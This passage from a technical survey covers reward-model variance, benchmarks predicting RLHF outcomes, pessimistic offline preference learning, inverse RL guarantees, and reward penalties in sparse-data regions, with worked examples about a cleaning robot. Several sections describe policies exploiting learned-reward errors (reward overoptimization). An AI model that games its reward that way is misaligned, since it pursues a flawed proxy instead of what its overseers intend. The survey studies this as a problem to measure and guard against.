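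The evidence for this claim is thin. The policies were scored by three separate reward models with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, barely better than the best reward models in the experiment. A policy could therefore win partly because the reward model it was trained on made the same errors as the one that scored it. All the results also come from one dataset and one reward-model architecture. Consistent with later work, the reward models that produced the best policies for relevance and completeness gave more varied rewards than the most accurate ones did, though for factuality they gave less varied rewards.

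### When an accurate reward slows training

Suppose a language model answers a question with A or B, each half the time, and almost never with C. The true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. A reward model that gives them 0.51, 0.50 and −1 ranks every pair correctly. But policy-gradient training raises an answer's probability according to how far its reward exceeds the policy's current average. A's reward exceeds the average by 0.005, compared with 0.5 under the true rewards, so training starts about 100 times more slowly. Rescaling the rewards to a standard range doesn't help because the difference between C and the other two takes up nearly all of that range.

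Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version. The quantity that matters is reward variance, which is how much the learned reward varies among answers that the policy is likely to write. If $v$ is this variance for the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts, then raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes at least a time proportional to

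$$v^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. It covers models that generate text one token at a time, but assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for a simpler kind of policy with one adjustable number per answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate reward scores one good answer much higher than all the others and ranks the rest wrongly. They also prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the initial policy, because a reward that gives clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers may give nearly equal scores to another's.

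They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with a strong reward model supplying the true reward. Five learned rewards differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own answers. A further reward kept the true reward's ranking but compressed the differences between answers. All were normalized to a common scale:

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
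|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the true score significantly more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward improved the true score more than training on the true reward, whose variance was only 0.256. After one epoch, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. Its correlation with a simple average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six rewards, and the negative one for accuracy is largely due to the compressed reward, which the researchers built to be accurate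 but slow to improve the true score.

Slow training is a different failure from reward exploitation. When training is slow, the optimization gap is positive because the policy hasn't yet found behavior that scores well even under the learned reward. Exploitation appears instead as the learned reward's error on the optimized policy. A developer can detect slow training because the learned score barely rises, whereas under exploitation that score looks excellent. More training helps when training is slow, but it makes exploitation worse.

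High variance doesn't protect against exploitation either. Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four public reward models. One reward model had the highest variance for every initial policy, and training with it raised the learned score most. But that reward model was inaccurate, and the true score did not rise correspondingly. Variance is irrelevant for best-of-$n$. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for this method because it uses only the reward's ranking of outputs.

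### Which offline tests predict training results

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of language models from Alibaba, found that reward-model benchmarks did not accurately predict the results of reinforcement learning, and called this a critical limitation. Researchers have since tested new benchmarks against training runs. The most predictive ones compare several answers per question from many language models, or check a reward model's reasoning as well as its final judgments.

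Accuracy on a varied and difficult test predicts best-of-$n$ performance well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on seven other tests, where each reward model chose the best of 16 answers.

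The same score was a much weaker predictor of PPO results. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models on a policy whose starting score was 54.1. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good ones, provided they matched the training setup. Results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Because of such mismatches, some of the benchmark's top scorers failed to improve the policy. Razin and colleagues' result about initial policies could explain this, but Malik and colleagues did not measure reward variance. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own policy instead of using the reward model itself.

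Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked at how to build the test pairs. They used mathematics, where the true reward is simply whether the answer is correct. For each of 14 reward models, they plotted learned and true scores for best-of-$n$ up to 1,024 answers. They measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one. Doing this directly takes more than 500,000 model runs per reward model, so they compared 16 cheaper test designs by how well each predicted the result. For one of their two policies, six of the designs explained the following shares of the variation ($r^2$):

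| Correct answers | Wrong answers | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| One solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.18 |
| One solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three style variants of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 |
| One solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
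| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

RewardBench uses the design in the top row for mathematics. Its human-written solutions average 219 tokens and its machine-written ones 407, so a reward model can score well by relying on length or style. Wrong answers from many models probably help because they contain more kinds of error, and an optimizer can exploit even one that the reward model misses. But the best predictors of overoptimization weren't the best predictors of PPO results. One design with an $r^2$ near 0.9 for overoptimization reached only 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against designing a benchmark solely to predict overoptimization.

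A study using human votes found a somewhat different result. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) used nine reward models to select training pairs for DPO and trained a copy of the same language model on each set. People then cast 12,190 votes between the trained models' answers, according to the team's own account in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. Accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes better than any other measure. The correlation was highest, at 0.80, when the team scored each reward model on its weaker categories instead of its average. They suggest that a language model can exploit a weakness in any category during training. DPO on a fixed set of answers gives it less opportunity to do so than reinforcement learning, which may be why plain accuracy worked so well.

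Two papers also report that more specialized benchmarks predict policy performance better than general ones. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 multilingual reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, compared with more than 60% for the paper's own benchmark. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write a rationale before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy alone predicted policy performance poorly, but a score that also checked the rationales had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with it. This score would penalize a reward model that prefers the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's length, which an optimizer could exploit.

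In each of these cases, the benchmark's creators also chose the training tasks used to validate it, which probably favors it. Even so, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), on reward models for individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-$n$ results and 0.37 with PPO results. The two older benchmarks it was compared with reached at most 0.09 for best-of-$n$ and 0.14 for PPO.

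## Coverage conditions and guarantees for pessimistic learning

The regret bound for a frozen reward has two coverage terms, one for the best policy and one for the policy the optimizer returns. Developers can't know the second term before optimization. Pessimistic algorithms score each policy by a cautious lower estimate of its value, which removes this term from the bound.

### Three options, one of them barely tried

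Suppose a fixed dataset records rewards between 0 and 1 for three options. Option C has only two samples, both equal to 1, although its true mean is 0.2. The averages for A and B are close to their true means. One simple lower estimate subtracts $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the average of $n$ samples:

| Option | Samples ($n$) | Average | Average minus $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
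| B | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| C | 2 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Choosing the highest average gives C, for a regret of 0.5. Choosing the highest lower estimate gives A.

As with random errors in the rewards of unvisited states, a lucky result like C's becomes more likely as the number of barely tried options grows.

The general argument takes only a few lines. Let $r(a)$ be the true mean of option $a$, $\hat r(a)$ its average in the data, and $b(a)$ a penalty at least as large as the error $|\hat r(a) - r(a)|$. Let $a^*$ be the best option. For the option $\hat a$ with the highest average, the most that can be proved is

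$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) \le b(a^*) + b(\hat a)$$

For the option $\check a$ with the highest lower estimate $\hat r - b$,

$$r(\check a) \ge \hat r(\check a) - b(\check a) \ge \hat r(a^*) - b(a^*) \ge r(a^*) - 2b(a^*)$$

The outer steps hold because the penalties are at least as large as the errors, and the middle step holds because $\check a$ has the highest lower estimate. The regret is therefore at most $2b(a^*)$, however little data there is on the chosen option.

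In the example, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is slightly too small to give this guarantee, since C's lower estimate of 0.29 still exceeds its true mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives penalties of 0.05 for A and B and 1.09 for C, which are large enough for all three options with 95% probability. The regret bound is then 0.10 with pessimism and 1.14 without it. The second bound is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

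Without pessimism, a guarantee requires all-policy coverage, meaning that the data cover every policy the optimizer might return. Otherwise, the learned reward could overrate a poorly covered policy enough for the optimizer to choose it. Pessimism reduces the requirement to single-policy coverage, where the data need to cover only the policy one wishes to match. For example, a robot that makes 20 two-way choices has about a million possible action sequences, but a log of one good sequence can be enough to match it.

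The inequalities also hold with any other option in place of $a^*$, so a pessimistic choice does nearly as well as the best option that the data cover well. However, it can miss a good option that has little data. If C's true mean were 0.9, the pessimistic rule would still choose A and lose 0.2.

### Learning from comparisons

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) apply this reasoning to rewards learned from preferences. They begin with single decisions, such as choosing a response to a prompt. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, and that people choose between two actions with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ is the set of weights that makes the recorded choices most probable.

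They measure the error of this estimate as

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top \big(\phi(s_i,a_i^1) - \phi(s_i,a_i^0)\big)\Big]^2$$

where $\theta^*$ contains the true weights. This is the average squared error in the difference between two rewards, taken over the recorded comparisons. Its square root shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the estimate converges. But it converges only for the kinds of comparison that the data contain, and Zhu and colleagues built an example in which acting greedily on the estimate still fails.

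Their example has four actions, which could be four ways for the mopping robot to clean. Bleach has a true weight of −1 because it damages the floor, and scrubbing the corners has a weight of 0.1:

| Way of cleaning | True reward |
|---|---|
| Bleach, corners scrubbed | −0.9 |
| Bleach, corners skipped | −1 |
| Plain water, corners skipped | 0 |
| Plain water, corners scrubbed | 0.1 |

All comparisons but one are between the two ways of using bleach, and they determine the weight for corners accurately. The remaining comparison, between bleach and plain water with the corners skipped in both, is the only evidence about bleach. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the owner chooses bleach 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted weight for bleach is positive, so the greedy policy uses bleach and loses at least 1 compared with the best action.

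For datasets of more than 500 comparisons, the proof puts the expected regret above 0.1. Adding more comparisons between the two ways of using bleach doesn't lower this figure. The measured error of the estimate still keeps falling, because the one misleading comparison contributes only $1/n$ of the average.

The pessimistic version keeps every set of weights within some distance $f$ of the estimate, where $f$ is large enough to include the true weights with high probability. It then scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these weights give it. Apart from a small regularization term, this comes to

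$$\hat J(\pi) = (\phi_\pi - v)^\top \hat\theta - f\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi - v)\big\|$$

Here $\phi_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector, $\Sigma$ is the matrix that records how the features varied across the comparisons, and $v$ is a fixed reference vector. Comparisons reveal only differences between actions, so the weight of a feature that every action shares cancels out. Without $v$, the penalty for that feature could be arbitrarily large.

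Suppose the reference action is to use plain water and skip the corners. The norm in the penalty is then about 1 for scrubbing the corners with plain water, and since $f$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, that action's penalty goes to zero as comparisons accumulate. For the bleach actions, the norm grows like $\sqrt{n}$, so their penalty stays roughly constant. As long as the retained weights include the true ones, the lowest value of using bleach under any retained weights is −0.9 or less, and the robot uses plain water.

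With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of the pessimistic policy is at most

$$C\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi_{\pi^*} - v)\big\|$$

where $C$ depends on the range of the rewards. Only the best policy $\pi^*$ appears in the coverage term, and any other policy can take its place if regret is measured against that policy instead. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same degree of coverage. They simulated the four-action example 100 times for each of several dataset sizes between 10 and 500 comparisons. The greedy policy's regret did not vanish, while that of the pessimistic policy did.

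The formula relies on fixed features, so developers have to approximate the penalty when the reward is a neural network.

### Why whole trajectories are harder to cover

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the guarantee to general classes of reward functions, including neural networks, and to rewards that depend on a whole trajectory. Their algorithm keeps the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all reward functions that explain the recorded preferences almost as well as the best-fitting one. It then chooses the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference policy:

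$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\, \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\, \big[J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

For any target policy $\pi_{\text{tar}}$, the true return of $\hat\pi$ falls short of the target's by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\, C_r^2\, \kappa^2 \log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $c$ is a constant and $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the reward class. The coverage coefficient $C_r$ compares two errors. One is the learned reward's error on the gap between the target and the reference, and the other is its typical error on the gaps between recorded trajectories.

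The coefficient is zero when the target is the reference policy itself. So if the reference is the behavior in the data, the learned policy is, with high probability, at least as good as that behavior, even when the data cover no better policy.

When one option wins almost every time, further wins hardly show how much better it is, and the factor $\kappa$ accounts for this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\kappa = 2 + e^x + e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the largest possible gap in reward. The bound on the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with $\kappa^2$, so raising $x$ from 2 to 5 multiplies it by about 250.

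Coverage of whole trajectories can be far worse than coverage of single steps. Suppose the robot makes 20 passes over the floor, and in the recorded behavior it uses soap or plain water on each pass with equal probability. The target policy always uses soap. The recorded behavior matches the target's action half the time on each pass, so the per-step concentrability coefficient is 2. But only about one recorded trajectory in a million uses soap on every pass, so the trajectory coefficient is $2^{20}$. Zhan and colleagues prove that a per-step coefficient of $C$ can correspond to a trajectory coefficient of $C^H$ over $H$ steps.

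How much this matters depends on the reward class. $C_r^2$ is at most the trajectory coefficient, and reaches it only in the worst case, when the class allows any function of the trajectory. If the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each pass, the algorithm can learn the effect of soap on the seventh pass from all the trajectories that used soap on that pass. $C_r^2$ is then at most 10 in this example, instead of about a million.

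However, Zhan and colleagues prove that with only per-step coverage, no amount of data brings the regret close to zero in some problems, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. Suppose one helper always cleans with soap in the morning and plain water in the evening, and another does the opposite. Every recorded day includes soap exactly once. By comparing these days, the owner can learn whether soap is more useful in the morning or in the evening, but not whether it is better than water. The owner's preferred policy might therefore be soap both times or water both times. The per-step coefficient for either policy is only 2, but neither complete trajectory appears in the data. If the log had a separate reward for each cleaning, the owner could tell whether soap is better than water.

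Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for learning from comparisons of individual actions that does not require coverage of whole trajectories. It assumes that people judge each action by the return it would lead to if every later action were optimal, and that the best action usually beats the alternatives by a clear margin. The data must still cover the states that the best policy visits, and the comparisons must include the full range of actions in those states.

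### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Newer results have relaxed these conditions only in part. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contributes a different algorithm, APPO, with a guarantee for the same setting. It keeps both main assumptions of the 2023 result, that the true reward belongs to the model class and that the trajectory coefficient of the best policy is bounded. Zhan and colleagues use a worst-case search that is computationally hard in general. According to the APPO paper, the version of their method for unknown environments also needs a number of unlabeled trajectories that grows with the square of the horizon.

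The APPO paper takes the 2023 lower bound to mean that trajectory preferences are strictly harder to learn from offline than recorded per-step rewards. A 2025 result qualifies that conclusion for a related kind of data, in which each trajectory has a score for its overall outcome. Learning from these scores does not require trajectory coverage. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) explains that regression can turn the scores into substitute rewards for each step, so the amount of data needed depends on the per-step coefficient of a single policy and not on the much larger trajectory coefficient.

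The example of the two helpers suggests how both results can be true. A total score for each day would not show whether soap helps, because the morning and evening choices are linked so that soap is used exactly once every day. If a single helper decided at random each time, soap would be used twice on a quarter of the days, and the totals would show whether it helps. Whether per-step coverage is enough therefore probably depends on how the recorded behavior was generated, as well as on how often each action appears.

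The 2026 paper assumes only single-policy coverage and includes a version for Bradley-Terry preferences. It also covers nonlinear objectives for whole trajectories, not just sums of per-step rewards. For some of these objectives, it finds that learning from outcomes may be statistically intractable and that guarantees need new measures of a problem's complexity.

### Which rewards fit a fixed set of demonstrations

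Demonstrations raise an additional problem, since even unlimited data can be compatible with many rewards. Lazzati and colleagues therefore study the feasible set, the set of all rewards under which the expert's policy earns the highest possible return. Earlier definitions also required the expert to be optimal in states it never reaches, where offline data can't show what it would do.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that offline data generally can't identify the feasible set even with this weaker definition, because whether a reward belongs to the set depends on where untried actions lead. They instead estimate two other sets. The inner set contains the rewards that fit the expert under every model of the environment consistent with the data. The outer set contains those that fit under at least one such model. The feasible set always lies between these two, and the researchers prove that no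 tighter pair can be learned from the same data.

Suppose the robot's log contains only kitchen mopping, and consider rewards of 1 for mopping the kitchen and 0 for using either door. The log doesn't show whether the kitchen door leads to the study or straight back to the kitchen:

| Reward for mopping the study | Fits if the door leads to the study | Fits if the door leads back to the kitchen | Belongs to |
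|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Yes | Yes | Both sets |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Both sets |
| 2 | No | Yes | Outer set only |

The inner set excludes the reward of 2, which would send the robot into the study. But it includes both −1 and 1, so we can't tell from it whether the owner would object to a mopped study. A robot that starts in the kitchen can safely use either reward, but one that starts in the study needs the correct one.

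The inner and outer sets have to be estimated from finite data. Estimates from IRLO, the simpler of the paper's two algorithms, can include rewards that don't fit the expert or leave out some that do. The other algorithm, PIRLO, adds pessimism about where recorded actions lead. This requires more data, but it ensures with high probability that the inner set contains only rewards that fit the expert and that the outer set contains every reward that does.

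IRLO needs only enough expert trajectories to include every state the expert visits, and this number doesn't depend on the desired accuracy. If a state appears in 1% of the expert's trajectories, about 300 trajectories give a 95% chance of including it. IRLO also uses a log of other behavior to learn where actions lead, and this log must grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$.

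A small error in the estimated reward doesn't guarantee a good policy. Lazzati and colleagues measure the distance between two rewards mainly by averaging their difference over the recorded data, as a held-out test does. They bound the resulting loss in value by this distance times $2/\rho_{\min}$, where $\rho_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarest recorded state-action pair. If that pair makes up 1% of the data at its step, the factor is 200.

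### How many demonstrations offline IRL needs

In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) give what they call the first guarantee for recovering sets of rewards in the standard offline setting. A behavior policy supplies the states in their data. For each state, the expert either shows an action or indicates whether the recorded action is one the expert would take.

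They describe the feasible rewards with a formula that follows from Ng and Russell's work in 2000. For each step $h$,

$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s') \mid s,a\big] - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } s\}$$

For any function $V$ and any nonnegative function $A$ within certain size limits, the formula gives a reward under which the expert is optimal. It can produce every feasible reward between −1 and 1. The terms with $V$ amount to potential shaping, and $A$ sets the penalty for departing from the expert's actions.

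Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism, estimates the transitions and the expert's actions from the data. It then subtracts a penalty that grows as the number of recorded visits falls. The penalty is large enough that, with high probability, the estimated reward never exceeds the corresponding true reward for any state and action. Zhao and colleagues prove that such a reward is safe to optimize if it is also nearly correct about the value of one good policy. Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be that policy's own regret, $\varepsilon$ the error in its value, and $\varepsilon'$ the shortfall of the optimizer under the learned reward. The regret of the resulting policy is then at most

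$$\varepsilon + \varepsilon' + 2\bar\varepsilon$$

As in the three-option example, no term depends on how well the data cover the policy that the optimizer chooses.

For small $\varepsilon$, the required number of recorded episodes is, up to logarithmic factors, on the order of

$$\frac{H^4\, S\, C^* \log \mathcal{N}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

$H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states and $\mathcal{N}$ the size of the family of value functions. $C^*$ is a concentrability coefficient for one chosen policy, based on an average of the visit ratios instead of their maximum. Halving the error requires four times as many episodes, and doubling the episode length requires up to 16 times as many. If all the data are expert trajectories and the goal is to evaluate the expert's own policy, the $H^4$ factor improves to $H^3$.

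Zhao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least on the order of $H^2 S C^* \min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $A$ here is the number of actions. When there are at least as many actions as states, this lower bound differs from the upper bound only by a factor of $H^2$ and logarithms. Apart from the factor $\log \mathcal{N}$, the upper bound resembles known results for offline reinforcement learning with recorded rewards, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder in this setting.

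The guarantee holds for every choice of $V$ and $A$ simultaneously, but it does not identify the pair that matches the owner's true reward. It therefore controls the statistical error without reducing the ambiguity. It holds even when $V$ and $A$ are both set to zero. The estimated reward is then only the penalty, and optimizing it keeps the policy where data are plentiful, regardless of what the owner wants.

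Lazzati and colleagues also consider the coverage requirements too demanding. They point out that Zhao and colleagues use the older definition, under which the expert must be optimal in every state. With partial coverage, the learned rewards make the expert nearly optimal only if the behavior policy is close enough to the expert's. All these bounds apply to environments small enough to list every state. Zhao and colleagues leave general function classes, such as neural networks, for future work.

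Zhu and colleagues' framework also includes maximum-entropy IRL, but with a very different coverage condition. The choice model in maximum-entropy IRL covers every trajectory available from the starting state, so a single demonstration counts as a comparison with every trajectory the demonstrator could have chosen but didn't. The coverage matrix therefore averages over all pairs of available trajectories, including trajectories that nobody demonstrated. For example, a log of kitchen mopping is also evidence about the study, because the owner could have gone there.

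This evidence is reliable only if the choice model is accurate. If the study was locked on the day of the recording, the algorithm infers that the owner dislikes the room, which may be false. The result also assumes that each action has a single known outcome, since the algorithm must sum over all available trajectories. The number of demonstrations in the bound grows with the square of the number of these trajectories. For 20 two-way choices, that square is about a trillion. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a different analysis could improve this dependence.

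### When the assumptions fail

Pessimism protects against errors that are reflected in the algorithm's uncertainty, but not when the true reward lies outside the model class. The robot with cleanliness and wetness sensors is an example. If the reward model uses both features, which always move together in the data, the retained rewards include one that puts all the weight on cleanliness. Under that reward, pouring water from the tank is worth nothing, so a pessimistic policy mops instead.

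Without the cleanliness sensor, the only rewards in the class are multiples of wetness, and the best fit gives wetness a weight of 1. Because wetness varies throughout the recorded clips, the data appear to cover this feature thoroughly. Pouring wets the floor five times as much as mopping. As comparisons accumulate, the penalty on pouring shrinks and the lower estimate of its reward approaches 5, compared with 1 for mopping. The pessimistic robot therefore pours, and more data make it more confident in that choice. The reward model that led Tien and colleagues' feeding robot to spill its food also lacked a feature it needed.

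A larger model class is more likely to include the true reward, but it also makes coverage harder to achieve, as in the 20-pass example, and increases the term $\log \mathcal{N}$. A guarantee that needs little data therefore usually depends on strong assumptions about the form of the reward.

Developers also can't check directly that the coefficient is finite for the best policy, since they don't know which policy that is. They can be more confident about the policy that produced the data, because its coefficient is 1. For human demonstrations, the most dependable guarantee is therefore performance close to the demonstrators' own. Any guarantee of much better performance requires either data that covers a policy the demonstrators may never have followed, or a reward class simple enough to extrapolate correctly to that policy.

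The guarantees allow for some human error. Zhan and colleagues permit any known, increasing relation between the reward gap and the probability of a preference. This includes Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, because the probability still rises with the gap. The guarantees don't cover systematic errors, such as those of Ibarz and colleagues' labelers, who cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. A pessimistic algorithm trained on such labels would find a good policy for the labelers' apparent reward instead of the game score.

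In the three-option example, suppose the people scoring B consistently rate it 0.3 too high. Its average rises to 0.8 and its lower estimate to 0.77, so the pessimistic rule chooses B over A. The penalty is small because there are 1,000 samples, even though they all contain the same error. The theory for demonstrations has a similar weakness. Zhao et al. and Lazzati et al. both assume that the expert's policy is exactly optimal for the true reward, so if the demonstrator habitually makes a mistake, the feasible set includes only rewards for which that mistake is optimal.

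## Lowering learned rewards where data are thin

A developer can make a learned reward pessimistic by lowering it for states and actions that the data hardly cover. Any ordinary optimizer can then maximize the lowered reward, and the penalty still applies if someone later trains another policy on it. The proof that pessimism needs data covering only one good policy assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the learned reward's error. No one can measure that error outside the data, so practical methods estimate it.

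### Raising rewards on records, lowering them in simulation

Yue and colleagues designed CLARE for a developer with two fixed datasets: some expert demonstrations, and other recordings of possibly poor behavior. They first train a model on all the recordings to predict the next state. The method then alternates between improving a policy inside this model and updating the reward to reduce the loss

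$$L(r) = Z_\beta \sum_{s,a} \hat\rho^{\pi} r \;-\; \sum_{s,a} \tilde\rho^{E} r \;-\; \sum_{s,a} \tilde\rho^{D} \beta\, r \;+\; Z_\beta\, \psi(r)$$

Here $\hat\rho^{\pi}$ is the current policy's occupancy measure in simulated runs, $\tilde\rho^{E}$ is each state-action pair's share of the expert data, and $\tilde\rho^{D}$ is its share of all the data. Reducing the first term lowers the reward on pairs the policy visits in simulation. The second term raises it on expert behavior, and the third adjusts it on each recorded pair by that pair's weight $\beta(s,a)$. The regularizer $\psi(r) = r^2$ keeps rewards from growing without limit. The factor $Z_\beta$ is 1 plus the average weight, which makes the total upward and downward pushes on the reward equal.

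If every weight is zero, the method is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning run inside a simulator. The weights depend on how far the developer can trust the simulator. Several networks each predict the next state and the noise in their own prediction, and the largest noise estimate serves as the uncertainty of a state-action pair. If an expert pair's uncertainty is above a chosen threshold, the pair gets a negative weight that exactly cancels the upward push on its reward. The method then spreads the canceled amount evenly over all pairs below the threshold, whether or not they came from the expert.

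Suppose there are 5,000 expert pairs and 5,000 others, and 1,000 of each exceed the threshold:

| Recorded pairs | Number | Weight $\beta$ | Share of the total upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, below threshold | 4,000 | 0.25 | 90% |
| Expert, above threshold | 1,000 | −2 | 0% |
| Other, below threshold | 4,000 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Other, above threshold | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

The rule therefore pushes the reward for poor behavior up somewhat if the simulator predicts that behavior well. If the mopping robot's second log contained a clumsy run in the owner's study, CLARE could slightly raise the reward for mopping there. CLARE's uncertainty estimate covers only where actions lead, not whether the owner would approve of them.

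Yue and colleagues derive the weights from a bound on how far a policy falls short of the expert. With true rewards between −1 and 1 and $J$ as the average reward per step,

$$J(\pi^E) - J(\pi) \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho^{\pi}}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(T, \hat T)\big] + 2 D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat\rho^{\pi}, \tilde\rho^{E}) + 2 D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\tilde\rho^{E}, \rho^{E})$$

$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The first term is the simulator's error where the policy visits, the second is the policy's departure from the demonstrations, and the third is the sampling error in the demonstrations. Moving the policy away from a demonstrated pair adds 2 per unit of occupancy to the second term, so it lowers the sum only where the simulator's error adds over 2 more per unit to the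 first term than it does at the best-modeled pairs. The threshold is used in place of this comparison because the simulator's true error is usually unknown.

The multiplier on the first term is 18 when $\gamma = 0.9$, so an average simulator error of 0.01 adds 0.18 to the bound. When $\gamma = 0.99$, the same error adds 1.98, and since the gap can never exceed 2, the bound rules out almost nothing. The learned reward does not appear in the bound, so the bound guarantees good results for any policy that stays near the demonstrations and in regions the simulator models accurately, whatever reward it was trained on.

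The experiments used four simulated walking robots and only 10,000 recorded state-action pairs. These are average returns over seven seeds, next to the best of five other methods in each case:

| Task | Expert | CLARE, half expert and half random data | Best other method | CLARE, all expert data | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5,010 | 2,874 | 257 | 4,991 | 2,445 |
| Hopper | 3,603 | 1,892 | 524 | 2,605 | 2,854 |
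| Ant | 5,173 | 1,960 | 1,000 | 3,940 | 1,798 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,749 | 1,114 | 124 | 4,975 | 3,751 |

CLARE also came first in all four tasks when the second half of the data was of medium quality. In tests with up to 100,000 pairs, it reached expert performance in every task once the dataset was large enough. One of the other methods ran maximum-entropy IRL with an offline algorithm that is pessimistic about values. Its returns were mostly close to zero, so pessimism about values alone was evidently not enough to compensate for flaws in the learned reward.

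However, the comparison doesn't isolate the reward update, because CLARE also penalizes the policy for departing from recorded actions. A more direct test used the learned reward to train a policy in the real environment. Training went well and was steadier than with the true reward. The best threshold varied between tasks, so Yue and colleagues tuned it. A developer with only a fixed dataset would have trouble tuning it, since comparing thresholds normally requires the true return.

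### Lowering rewards around the demonstrations

*SR-Reward* needs neither a simulator nor a second dataset. It rewards state-action pairs according to how much the demonstrator's later behavior resembles what is common in the demonstrations. The method is based on the successor representation, a discounted count of the features that the demonstrator will encounter from a given point on:

$$M(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\, M(s',a')$$

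where $\phi$ is a vector of features, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next recorded state and action. The reward is the length of the vector $M$. A demonstrator's frequent habits therefore earn a high reward whether or not they serve the task.

To limit extrapolation errors, *SR-Reward* uses negative sampling. The training procedure adds random noise to a recorded state and action, and teaches the network that the noisy copy is worth

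$$r(\tilde s, \tilde a) = e^{-d/\sigma^2}\, r(s,a)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the copy and the original in features and actions. With $\sigma = 1$, a copy at a distance of 0.5 keeps 61% of the original reward, and one at a distance of 2 keeps 14%. To test this, the researchers added noise to expert trajectories for a simulated hand that moves a ball. The learned return dropped steeply with negative sampling, but without it the corrupted trajectories scored almost as well as the originals.

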